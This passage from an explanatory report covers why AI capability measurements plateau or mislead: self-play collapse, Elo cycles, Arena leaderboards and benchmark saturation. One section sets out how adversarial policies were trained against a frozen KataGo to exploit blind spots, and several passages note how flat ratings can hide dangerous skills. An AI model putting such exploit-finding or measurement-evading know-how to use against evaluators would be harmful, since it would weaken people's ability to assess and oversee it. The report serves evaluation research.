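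When Bailey and colleagues used only this reward, the setter's problems became increasingly convoluted, a case of problem-setter collapse. Eventually, more than 80% had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times their original length. The solver had more solvable practice problems, but the extra practice did not help it prove its target theorems.

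The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the guide, which graded each new problem. It gave 0 to 5 points for relevance to the unsolved theorem, 0 to 4 for the complexity of the conclusion, and 1 for redundant assumptions if there were any. The combined score was

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero, and an automatic zero if complexity was 3 or 4. A highly relevant problem with a simple conclusion and no redundancy scored 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, while an equally relevant but convoluted one scored nothing. Bailey and colleagues multiplied this score by the original reward, so that difficulty paid only when the problem was also relevant and clear.

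They measured progress by the share of the 3,323 problems that the solver had proved at least once, and fitted the same kind of sigmoid to it. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of their best reinforcement learning method without self-play. Removing the guide lowered the ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, so the guide accounts for only part of this gain. That difference is not much larger than the 1.1% by which the estimate varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the guide was also ahead throughout training, and that lead does not depend on the fit.

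Other variants help explain where the rest of the gain came from. A setter that wrote problems without a guide and without seeing the unsolved theorems did no better than reinforcement learning alone. A setter that saw the theorems but was never trained did somewhat better, until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the setter tended to write.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family solved in four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, so this comparison doesn't show that it is the better prover in general. The result still shows that further training can take a model well past a level that looked like its limit. Reinforcement learning alone had left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million generated answers, and self-play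 solved nearly 10% of them over a run of 8 million answers.

### Entropy collapse

The solver can also cause self-play to stall. The entropy of a model's output measures how varied its answers are. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy because it makes successful answers more likely and others less likely. If entropy falls so far that the model gives nearly the same answer every time, this is called entropy collapse.

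When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with an update rule called CISPO, the solver came to prove most problems either every time or never. The setter earned no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from and did not improve. The ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

A lack of variety can also stop the solver from learning. Many update rules, including CISPO, compare each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from. With 16 independent attempts, this happens 44% of the time if each has a 95% chance of success, and 85% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Average reward can therefore plateau because few problems are at the right difficulty, even if the training set still contains many that the model cannot solve.

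Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO as the best update rule for their recipe, but it was the worst of the three that Bailey and colleagues compared. Rankings of methods in one setting evidently don't reliably predict their rankings in another. Entropy isn't a dependable warning either. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell almost identically with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, although the larger batch gave much better results on separate tests.

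### Curves that rise and then fall

Self-play can level off at different times for models of different sizes. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a setter and a solver to teach small models to call software tools, such as a function that books flights, without human-written examples. The setter earned the most reward for tasks the solver got right 25% to 75% of the time. Over three rounds, a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score on five tests rose from 24.9% to 47.8%.

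When self-play continued for five rounds, the smaller models peaked at around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3-billion-weight model kept improving. The paper suggests that the setter and solver reach a balance in which neither challenges the other, and that this takes longer in a larger model. Five rounds are too few to show whether the larger model would have levelled off later. The plateau came from the training method, since self-play followed by training on human-curated examples after the third round gave better results than either method alone.

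Training for longer can also make a model worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a setter-and-solver method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-weight model. Accuracy on held-out maths problems peaked at round 4, and a sustained decline began at round 9. To see whether the model was still getting anything new to learn from, they fitted a small language model to the text of each round and used it to score the next:

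gain in round t = average loss on round t − average loss on round t − 1

The small model had seen only round t − 1, so a positive gain means the new round contains patterns missing from the previous one. The gain reached zero at round 3, just before accuracy peaked. R-Zero has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Once the problems stop containing new patterns, further training mostly reinforces the answers the model already tends to give, including wrong ones.

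A model can get worse with further training even when a program checks every answer. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on competitive programming tasks. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several different random seeds showed the same rise and fall. Lin thinks the success rate fell because continued training narrowed the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn reward.

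Lin also tried to limit the damage in chains of ten short runs, each starting from the end of the last. With the basic method, the average success rate at the end of the chain was 11.8%. It rose to 22.2% when Lin carried forward the best checkpoint from each run and stopped the next run soon after the step at which the previous one had peaked. With GRPO, a different update rule, the rate was 20.7% without early stopping, but the average run still ended about 17 percentage points below its own peak, as it had with the basic method.

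Khatri and colleagues link some of their unstable runs to truncated answers. When the system cut off 10% to 15% of answers at the length limit, performance usually began to fall and did not recover unless someone intervened.

A falling curve is no more reassuring about dangerous capabilities than a flat one, because developers save checkpoints and could still use an earlier, more capable one. In Lin's longest run, someone testing only the final network would have found almost no ability, but a checkpoint from step 50 could solve four fifths of the tasks.

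### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

The goal of some training methods limits how good a model can become. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of self-play in which a model learns to favour expert-written answers over its own earlier ones. In theory, the model's answers converge on the expert ones, after which it can learn nothing more from comparing them. More training on the same examples would not raise this limit, though better examples would.

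Reinforcement learning has no such examples to copy, but sceptics argue that it has a similar limit. They think it only makes a model more reliable at things the pretrained base model could already do. If so, better reinforcement learning would bring a model closer to the limit set by pretraining but would not raise that limit.

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As Cheng and colleagues recount, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised scores when k was small but lowered them when k was large. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts. Suppose, for example, that a test contains two problems, which the base model solves 30% and 1% of the time. Its pass@1, the usual measure, is 15.5%, and in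 1,024 attempts it is almost certain to solve both. If training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 1% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@1,024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues most often saw this pattern, especially in maths. They also sorted the answers to 240 questions by the strategy each answer used. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the model trained on maths used 2.66.

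Some of Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that training can add new strategies. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can raise pass@k just by making rare strategies more common. The evidence so far is compatible with a good deal of this sharpening and does not settle whether training also adds new strategies.

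The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem. If a model produces a working plan once in 1,000 attempts, someone who cannot tell good plans from bad ones will get little use out of it. Training that raises the rate to one in two makes the ability usable, whether or not the base model already had it in some sense. Where attempts are easy to check, as when an attacker can run code and see whether it breaks into a test system, even the base model's rare successes could be useful. The sharpening view also makes a flat pass@1 less reassuring, because a high pass@k at large k would mean that better training could still raise pass@1 substantially. Any limit set by pretraining also lasts only until the next base model is trained.

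### GPT-4's year at the top

Progress across the whole AI industry can slow so much that the training method seems to have reached its limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. No released model scored higher until almost a year later, at the end of February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5.

The data are consistent with more progress than that. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If the errors were independent, which is only roughly true of scores fitted on a common scale, a rise of about 6 points would be consistent with the data, as much as the best non-reasoning models have gained in an average year.

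Models behind the leader were also improving quickly. Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, seven points below the model Anthropic released the following February. Among models that anyone could download, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 in February 2023 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B scored 118.0 that December. The methods of the time were still producing gains, but no model had yet passed GPT-4.

The best score rose quickly after February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 142.7 in December, 16 points above the best score when the climb began. The slopes were 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, but releases of the two kinds overlapped in time, so these are not the rates of progress before and after a single change. By themselves, they don't show that the old way of building models had reached its limit and that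 reasoning models overcame it.

The figure of 6 points a year also averages two very different years. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and by 11 points in the year to February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, estimates that progress in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A break date estimated from so few leading models could easily be some months off. Even so, the scores show that non-reasoning models had left the plateau before reasoning models appeared. Reasoning added a good deal more, since o1 scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite coming out two months earlier.

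The flat year showed that no company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4, but not whether the other companies lacked a better method, had not finished training a bigger model, or were still catching up. Each explanation would have produced much the same line, but with different implications for what comes next. A regulator who relaxed testing in February 2024 because the line was flat would have been assuming that methods had stopped improving, and by December that assumption was wrong. One episode cannot show how often plateaus end this way, particularly one that people remember because of what followed.

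## Ratings that depend on the opponents

GPT-4's flat year appeared in scores on standard tests. A rating based on games can go flat because the opponents are too weak to reveal an improvement, or because they all play alike. It can also rise when the player has not improved against anyone outside that group of opponents.

### The Elo formula and what it assumes

Most of these ratings descend from a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give its forecasting formula in a form equivalent to

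P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the games, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the forecast, and K is usually 16 or 32. An expected win therefore earns very little. Someone who already has all the results can skip these updates and fit every rating at once, choosing the values that make the results most probable. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and its forecasts have the same form.

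The formula assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. It also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A is 200 above C, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of their games even if the two have never met.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that leads may not add up even when skill is transitive. Suppose player 1 beats each of two others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best of the three, because it is favored against both others. But when every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings rank players by total wins. Player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 wins per round and player 1 only 1.10, so player 2 gets the higher rating.

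### Opponents too weak to show progress

Suppose every member of a pool has the same rating and a newcomer beats them 99% of the time. By Elo's formula, the newcomer leads them by 400 log₁₀(0.99/0.01), or about 800 points. A second newcomer who beats them 99.9% of the time leads by about 1,200 points, and should beat the first newcomer in ten games out of eleven.

It is hard to tell the two players apart from 200 games against the pool. On average, the first loses about two games and the second loses 0.2. But the first has a 13% chance of winning all 200, and the second has an 18% chance of losing at least one. If a player loses exactly one game, the 95% confidence interval for their lead runs from about 620 to 1,560 points, which includes both players' leads. A player who loses no games has no finite rating. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on ranking computer-using AI agents, explains that the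 fit has a solution only if chains of wins and chains of losses connect every player to every other.

An improvement in win rate from 99% to 99.9% would look like a plateau on a graph of win rates, and much the same on a graph of running Elo ratings. With K = 16, a player rated 800 points above its opponent gains 0.16 points for a win. If that player's win rate suddenly rose to 99.9% and the pool's ratings stayed fixed, its rating would rise by only about 26 points over the next 200 games, out of the 400 points it should eventually gain.

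### Cycles and copies

In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. All three have the same number of wins, so they get the same Elo rating. The formula then gives each side a 50% chance in every pairing, although every result is certain.

Real programs form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of these programs beat one another in a circle, and the ratings implied the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

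| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

A rating also depends on how many opponents of each kind are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate a player's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. If nine copies of B are added and everyone plays everyone equally often, the new fit puts A 140 points above the Bs and 281 points above C. That gap implies that A should beat C 83% of the time, even though C still beats A 75% of the time.

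Copies of a player can also hide a real difference between two others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats C 90% of the time, and B is close to both, losing 55% of its games to A and winning 52% against C. With one B in the pool, ratings fitted to the results predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten, the prediction drops to 63%, because the pool has filled up with players between A and C.

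Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which scores each player against the mixture of opponents that is hardest to beat, so adding copies of a player doesn't change the scores. Lanctot and colleagues object that these scores can change sharply depending on which players are included. They prefer methods from voting theory. One of these, maximal lotteries, is also unaffected by copies and identifies groups of players that form cycles.

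### Self-play that goes in circles

Self-play tends to produce pools of opponents that are awkward for ratings, because a network plays against its own earlier versions. The central problem in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) is that self-play relies on small improvements adding up. If each version beats the one before, the latest should beat them all, but in a cyclic game it may not.

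Suppose training cycles repeatedly through three styles, and each new version beats the last 75% of the time. A researcher who tests each version only against its predecessor will add 191 points every time. The ninth version will be rated more than 1,500 points above the first, yet it will lose to the first in three games out of four. If another researcher has all nine play one another, the versions will get equal ratings, so the same training will produce a flat curve instead of a steep one.

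A network can also gain rating against its earlier versions without forming a cycle with them. It may learn to exploit a mistake that only those versions make, which won't help against an outside opponent. Playing more games within the same family of versions may not expose the problem. A player that seems to beat everyone may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has built yet.

### Games as spinning tops

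How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among serious players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles compete, and narrow again near perfect play.

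"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long games can contain huge cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Players can spend their early moves signalling who they are, then produce the result assigned in advance to that pair. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play these strategies, so the proof doesn't show how often capable players form cycles.

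Czarnecki and colleagues looked for evidence of this in nine real games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, with roughly 1,000 agents per game. Most agents were search programs with different depths and random seeds, and some played to lose. The StarCraft II agents came instead from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They compiled the results of every pairing and sorted the agents into layers. To do this, they found the mixture of agents that no agent could beat on average, set its members aside, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength, as the spinning-top account predicts. They did not have this shape in Blotto, a game that theorists use to study cycles.

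Further simulations tested learning in populations of different sizes. Each started with the weakest agents and, at every step, replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled without getting stronger. Larger ones became stronger but got stuck in cycles before reaching the best strategies. Above a critical size, the population reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. If this carries over to real training, some self-play plateaus will disappear when the learner faces a wider range of opponents.

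Human chess seems to have the same shape. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion records of online games and found that cycles were most common between ratings of about 1,300 and 1,700, where most players are. They suggest that cycles make it hard for people to improve beyond that level. This is plausible, but finding cycles and players concentrated at the same ratings isn't enough to establish it.

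### A plateau that moved with a wider set of opponents

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) tests this with agents that learn. The agents played single rallies of simulated badminton, choosing where to hit the shuttle and where to move afterwards. For the first 3 million training steps, each agent trained mainly against its own recent versions, and its rating levelled off near the end of that period. When training continued with only recent opponents, ratings stayed near the plateau. When 70% of opponents instead came from a broad selection of the agent's past versions and 10% were simple hand-written players, the agents kept improving and levelled off at around 5 to 6 million steps.

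The comparison covered five independent runs, and Ding put both groups on one scale by having them play shared opponents. The plateau at 3 million steps therefore means the agents had really stopped getting stronger against that pool, probably because of whom they trained against. Ding changed several things about the mix of opponents at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The later plateau is also uncertain, because training ended at 6 million steps. The shared opponents came from the same project, so the ratings don't show how the agents would fare against players trained elsewhere.

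Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some did worse against an older style of play than their ratings implied. Each pair played 200 rallies, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or 50 rating points, when the win rate is near 50%. A small rating gain between neighbouring versions is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### A superhuman Go program with a hole in it

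According to the spinning-top account, cycles should be rare among very strong players. Go seemed a good example until Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo had learned by playing itself. The adversaries learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when they searched ahead, they used its network to predict its replies. They could query the network but not see its weights. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversaries began to win.

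The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the procedure against the patched program. The new adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary searched 600 positions per move, and its results depended on how far KataGo searched:

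| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 positions | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes it more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human who plays normally, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle. People can also learn the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

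In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training compute by about half. Using a variant of the same trick, it won 47% of 400 games when the new network searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The attack now needed more training and succeeded less often, but the weakness remained. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind on KataGo's side might eventually make it impractical to exploit.

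Such a weakness would barely lower an ordinary rating. Suppose a program beats each of 99 equal opponents 90% of the time, which gives it a lead of 382 points. If one adversary joins the pool, beating the program 97% of the time and losing to everyone else, the program's fitted lead falls to 364 points. An observer could easily dismiss that drop as noise. KataGo's high rating accurately summarized its games against normal opponents but gave no information about its worst case.

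The adversary's own rating would mislead people in the opposite direction. The adversary loses to amateurs, so its rating against normal players would be low and would stay low however well it learned to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But a system with a low, flat rating for general skill at cyberattacks could still have learned to defeat one particular defence.

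### Leaderboards of language models

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and the top 15 models were within 34 points of each other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the leader had only a 55% chance of winning a vote against the model in 15th place. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, scored 1,502, one point below the much older Claude Opus 4.6.

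The top score rose slightly. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of AI models from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the leader at the start of August at 1,509 points, with a margin of error of 6. The 18-point increase by late November probably exceeds the noise, and it means that voters would prefer the new leader to the old one about 53% of the time.

Two models can receive similar votes and still differ widely in ability. IT之家 notes in its November edition that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test. Arena describes the text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat. If two models answer an everyday question well, a voter may choose between them on tone or layout, in which case being better at writing attack code does not raise a model's rating.

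Arena narrows the gaps further by counting a tie as half a win for each model, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains. If one model wins 60% of the decisive votes, those votes alone give it a lead of 70 points. Counting ties shrinks that lead to 45 points if they make up 35% of all votes. Ties are evidence that voters had no preference between two chat answers, but the models may still differ greatly on harder tasks.

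*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one score per model can predict votes, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The scores predicted votes between unrelated models well, but between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). Between different sizes of one model generation, they were 1.26 times as large. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a gap of 105 rating points. Their results against other models implied 60.3%, or 73 points. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

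Bakshi and colleagues argue that closely related models share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few that differ. Arena's scores therefore tend to understate how much a developer's new version improves on its old one. But the effect multiplies an existing gap, so it cannot turn a near-tie into a large advance. A 10-point lead behaves like one of about 14 points, which is still close to even. Statistical models that allow for rock-paper-scissors cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't, and correcting for how closely the AI models are related barely changed the rankings. Cycles therefore probably don't explain the bunching at the top of Arena, at least if recent votes resemble those in the study.

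The source of the votes can also change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a trial that turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena also had to correct for two new biases, one of which favoured the answer on the left. It expected some scores to shift slightly. A small movement in scores around that date, or the lack of one, could therefore come from the change in votes instead of the models.

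### How to expose a pool artefact

Results against fixed outside opponents can show whether a plateau comes from the pool. For the Hex agents, the outside opponent was MoHex, a program that played perfectly. In games without a perfect player, researchers can use a set of frozen programs of different strengths, as long as some are close to the player's level, because lopsided results give imprecise ratings. After 200 games, the uncertainty interval is about 100 rating points wide against an equal opponent, but more than 900 points wide against an opponent that wins only one game. If results against outsiders keep improving while the pool rating is flat, the player is making progress that the pool rating doesn't reflect. When the pool rating climbs but the outside results don't move, the player has probably just learned to beat the related agents in its pool.

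A full table of pairings shows weaknesses that an average hides. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) reports perfect scores for a new agent against several scripted opponents. When all 14 opponents played one another, those scripted opponents ranked in the weaker half of the pool. The table also showed that the starting position could decide a match. On one map, a bot called coacAI lost all ten games against one opponent when it started on one side and won all ten when it started on the other.

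A table also provides a direct test for cycles. For any three players, each win rate converts to a rating gap. If Elo's assumptions hold, the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A should add up to zero, apart from noise. In the cycle where each player beats the next 75% of the time, they add up to 573.

Comparing every pair of models directly takes many games. Arena's 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, so even 9.2 million votes, spread evenly, would provide only about 100 per pair, with a margin of error of around 10 percentage points on each. Smaller contests can also have too few games. *Age of LLM* (2026), which sets language models against each other in a strategy game, ranks them by points per match, although they faced different mixes of opponents. Adjusting for the opponents with a Bradley–Terry fit still left the top three with overlapping intervals. The paper recommends at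 least 20 matches per pairing, with the players swapping sides. To investigate a plateau, a developer could start with a table of only the leading models and their predecessors.

Testing against outside opponents and publishing a full table of results would probably have missed KataGo's weakness, because no available opponent could exploit it. Go players had used the program since 2019, apparently without discovering the weakness. Finding it requires freezing the player and training opponents against it. A successful opponent's win rate shows that the player is at least that exploitable, but a failure to find one is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. The first adversary did not win a single game against the patched KataGo, but a second one, trained with about 100 times as much compute, won almost all of its games. A developer who reports that no trained opponent could beat a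 system should therefore also report how much compute was used to train the opponents.

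## Benchmarks that can no longer tell models apart

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right, regardless of how other models do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores usually start near the minimum because most questions are too hard, climb as models improve, and then bunch near the maximum. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, has gone through much of this progression in under two years. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools.

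### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the test's ceiling, which they infer from the results. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition of saturation does not depend on human-level scores, because models that all outperform people may still differ from one another.

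The difference matters for forecasting because scores on a stagnant test still have plenty of room to rise, while scores on a saturated test do not. Models may be stuck on a stagnant test because they share a weakness, or they may be improving in ways the test is too noisy or too coarse to detect. A new kind of model can make the scores rise again. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of such a test.

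To measure how tightly the leaders bunch, they compute an index in four steps:

1. Take the scores of the five best models. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅.
2. Estimate the noise in the gap between them as SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], where n is the number of questions.
3. Divide the gap by the noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Compute the index, S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and requires a gap of no more than 0.6 standard errors. A value of at least 0.9 counts as very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

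Akhtar and colleagues' formula uses the best observed score in place of a test's true ceiling, so it always treats the leading model as having reached the ceiling. Five models tied at 40% would get an index of 1, the same as five models tied at 99%. They acknowledge this and say that the reliable estimates of noise and ceilings needed to tell the two cases apart rarely exist. The figure of 29 therefore counts tests on which the leading models score about the same, and scores on some of those tests may have stalled below the true ceiling.

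It also depends heavily on step 2, which replaces n with its square root. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 0.95, and the fifth-best scores 0.90.

| Questions counted | Noise in the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all of them) | 1.2 points | 4.26 | 0.00000001 | Very low |
| 32 (the square root) | 6.6 points | 0.76 | 0.56 | Moderate |
| 1 (test size ignored) | 37 points | 0.13 | 0.98 | Very high |

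The same two scores can land at either end of the scale or in the middle, depending on how much the question count is discounted. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the index is a fairly dependable guide to which tests are more compressed than others, but the "nearly half" figure, 29 benchmarks, depends on the chosen discount. Counting every question reduces the noise and lowers the index for any test, so that number could only fall.

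Some discount may be justified because questions often resemble one another and leaderboards mix results obtained in slightly different ways, and the textbook formula accounts for neither. But Akhtar and colleagues did not base the square root on a measurement of that extra noise. A developer who wants to know whether a particular test still distinguishes between models would learn more from the gap and a measured error for that test than from its band.

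### What goes with saturation

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index. The age effect is modest. 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old had high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself.

The effect of test size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. With scores of 0.95 and 0.90, a test of 100 questions has an index of 0.83 and a test of 10,000 has an index of 0.16. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, which is a good reason to write more questions, but this arithmetic effect is not evidence that models take longer to master a large test.

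Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private did not protect benchmarks from saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would have run from about 7% to 93%. Privacy stops a model from memorising the answers, but the study is too small to show how much difference that makes to a test's useful life. The finding still casts doubt on the idea that a private test will stay informative indefinitely, since models can improve at the kind of question it contains without seeing the questions.

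In the better-balanced comparison of answer formats, scores bunched about as much on the 31 open-ended tests as on the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. Tests written by experts remained better at telling models apart than others of similar age. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

### Faulty keys and false ceilings

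When a test's answer key contains errors, scores level off below 100% and the models appear to have reached a limit. Such errors caused MMLU's ceiling of about 93%. Programming tests have no answer key, but the programs that check the answers can also be faulty.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in many of the tasks that models often fail, these tests reject working solutions. Some tests accept only one way of fixing the problem, and others check for things that the description doesn't mention.

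Suppose that 10% of the tasks have checks like these, and that a model improves from solving 95% of all tasks to solving 99%. Its failure rate has fallen by four fifths, but its score rises only from 85.5% to 89.1%. On 500 tasks, the usual formula requires a difference of about 4 points, so this 3.6-point gain would count as noise. With sound checks, the scores would be 95% and 99%, and the required difference would be only about 2 points. The faulty checks make the improvement harder to detect because they both shrink the measured gain and raise the required difference.

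OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflect how much of the relevant projects a model saw during training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a check that a better programmer would fail, for example because the check requires the same function name. A rise above a false ceiling may therefore come from memorization, and models may be improving even while their scores stay flat below it.

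Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test material that had leaked into training data. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but also about 20 months older on average. The faults may have made models' scores bunch together, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

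Even a few faulty tasks can ruin a measurement of reliability. METR (2026) estimates that showing a model succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of a given length would take about 300 varied tasks of that length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were broken, every model would level off at 98% and none would meet the standard. An observer might conclude that AI is inherently unreliable, when the broken tasks had caused the plateau.

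### One scale for models and questions

An overall score gives every question equal weight, although some reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is, and puts both on one scale. In its common form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

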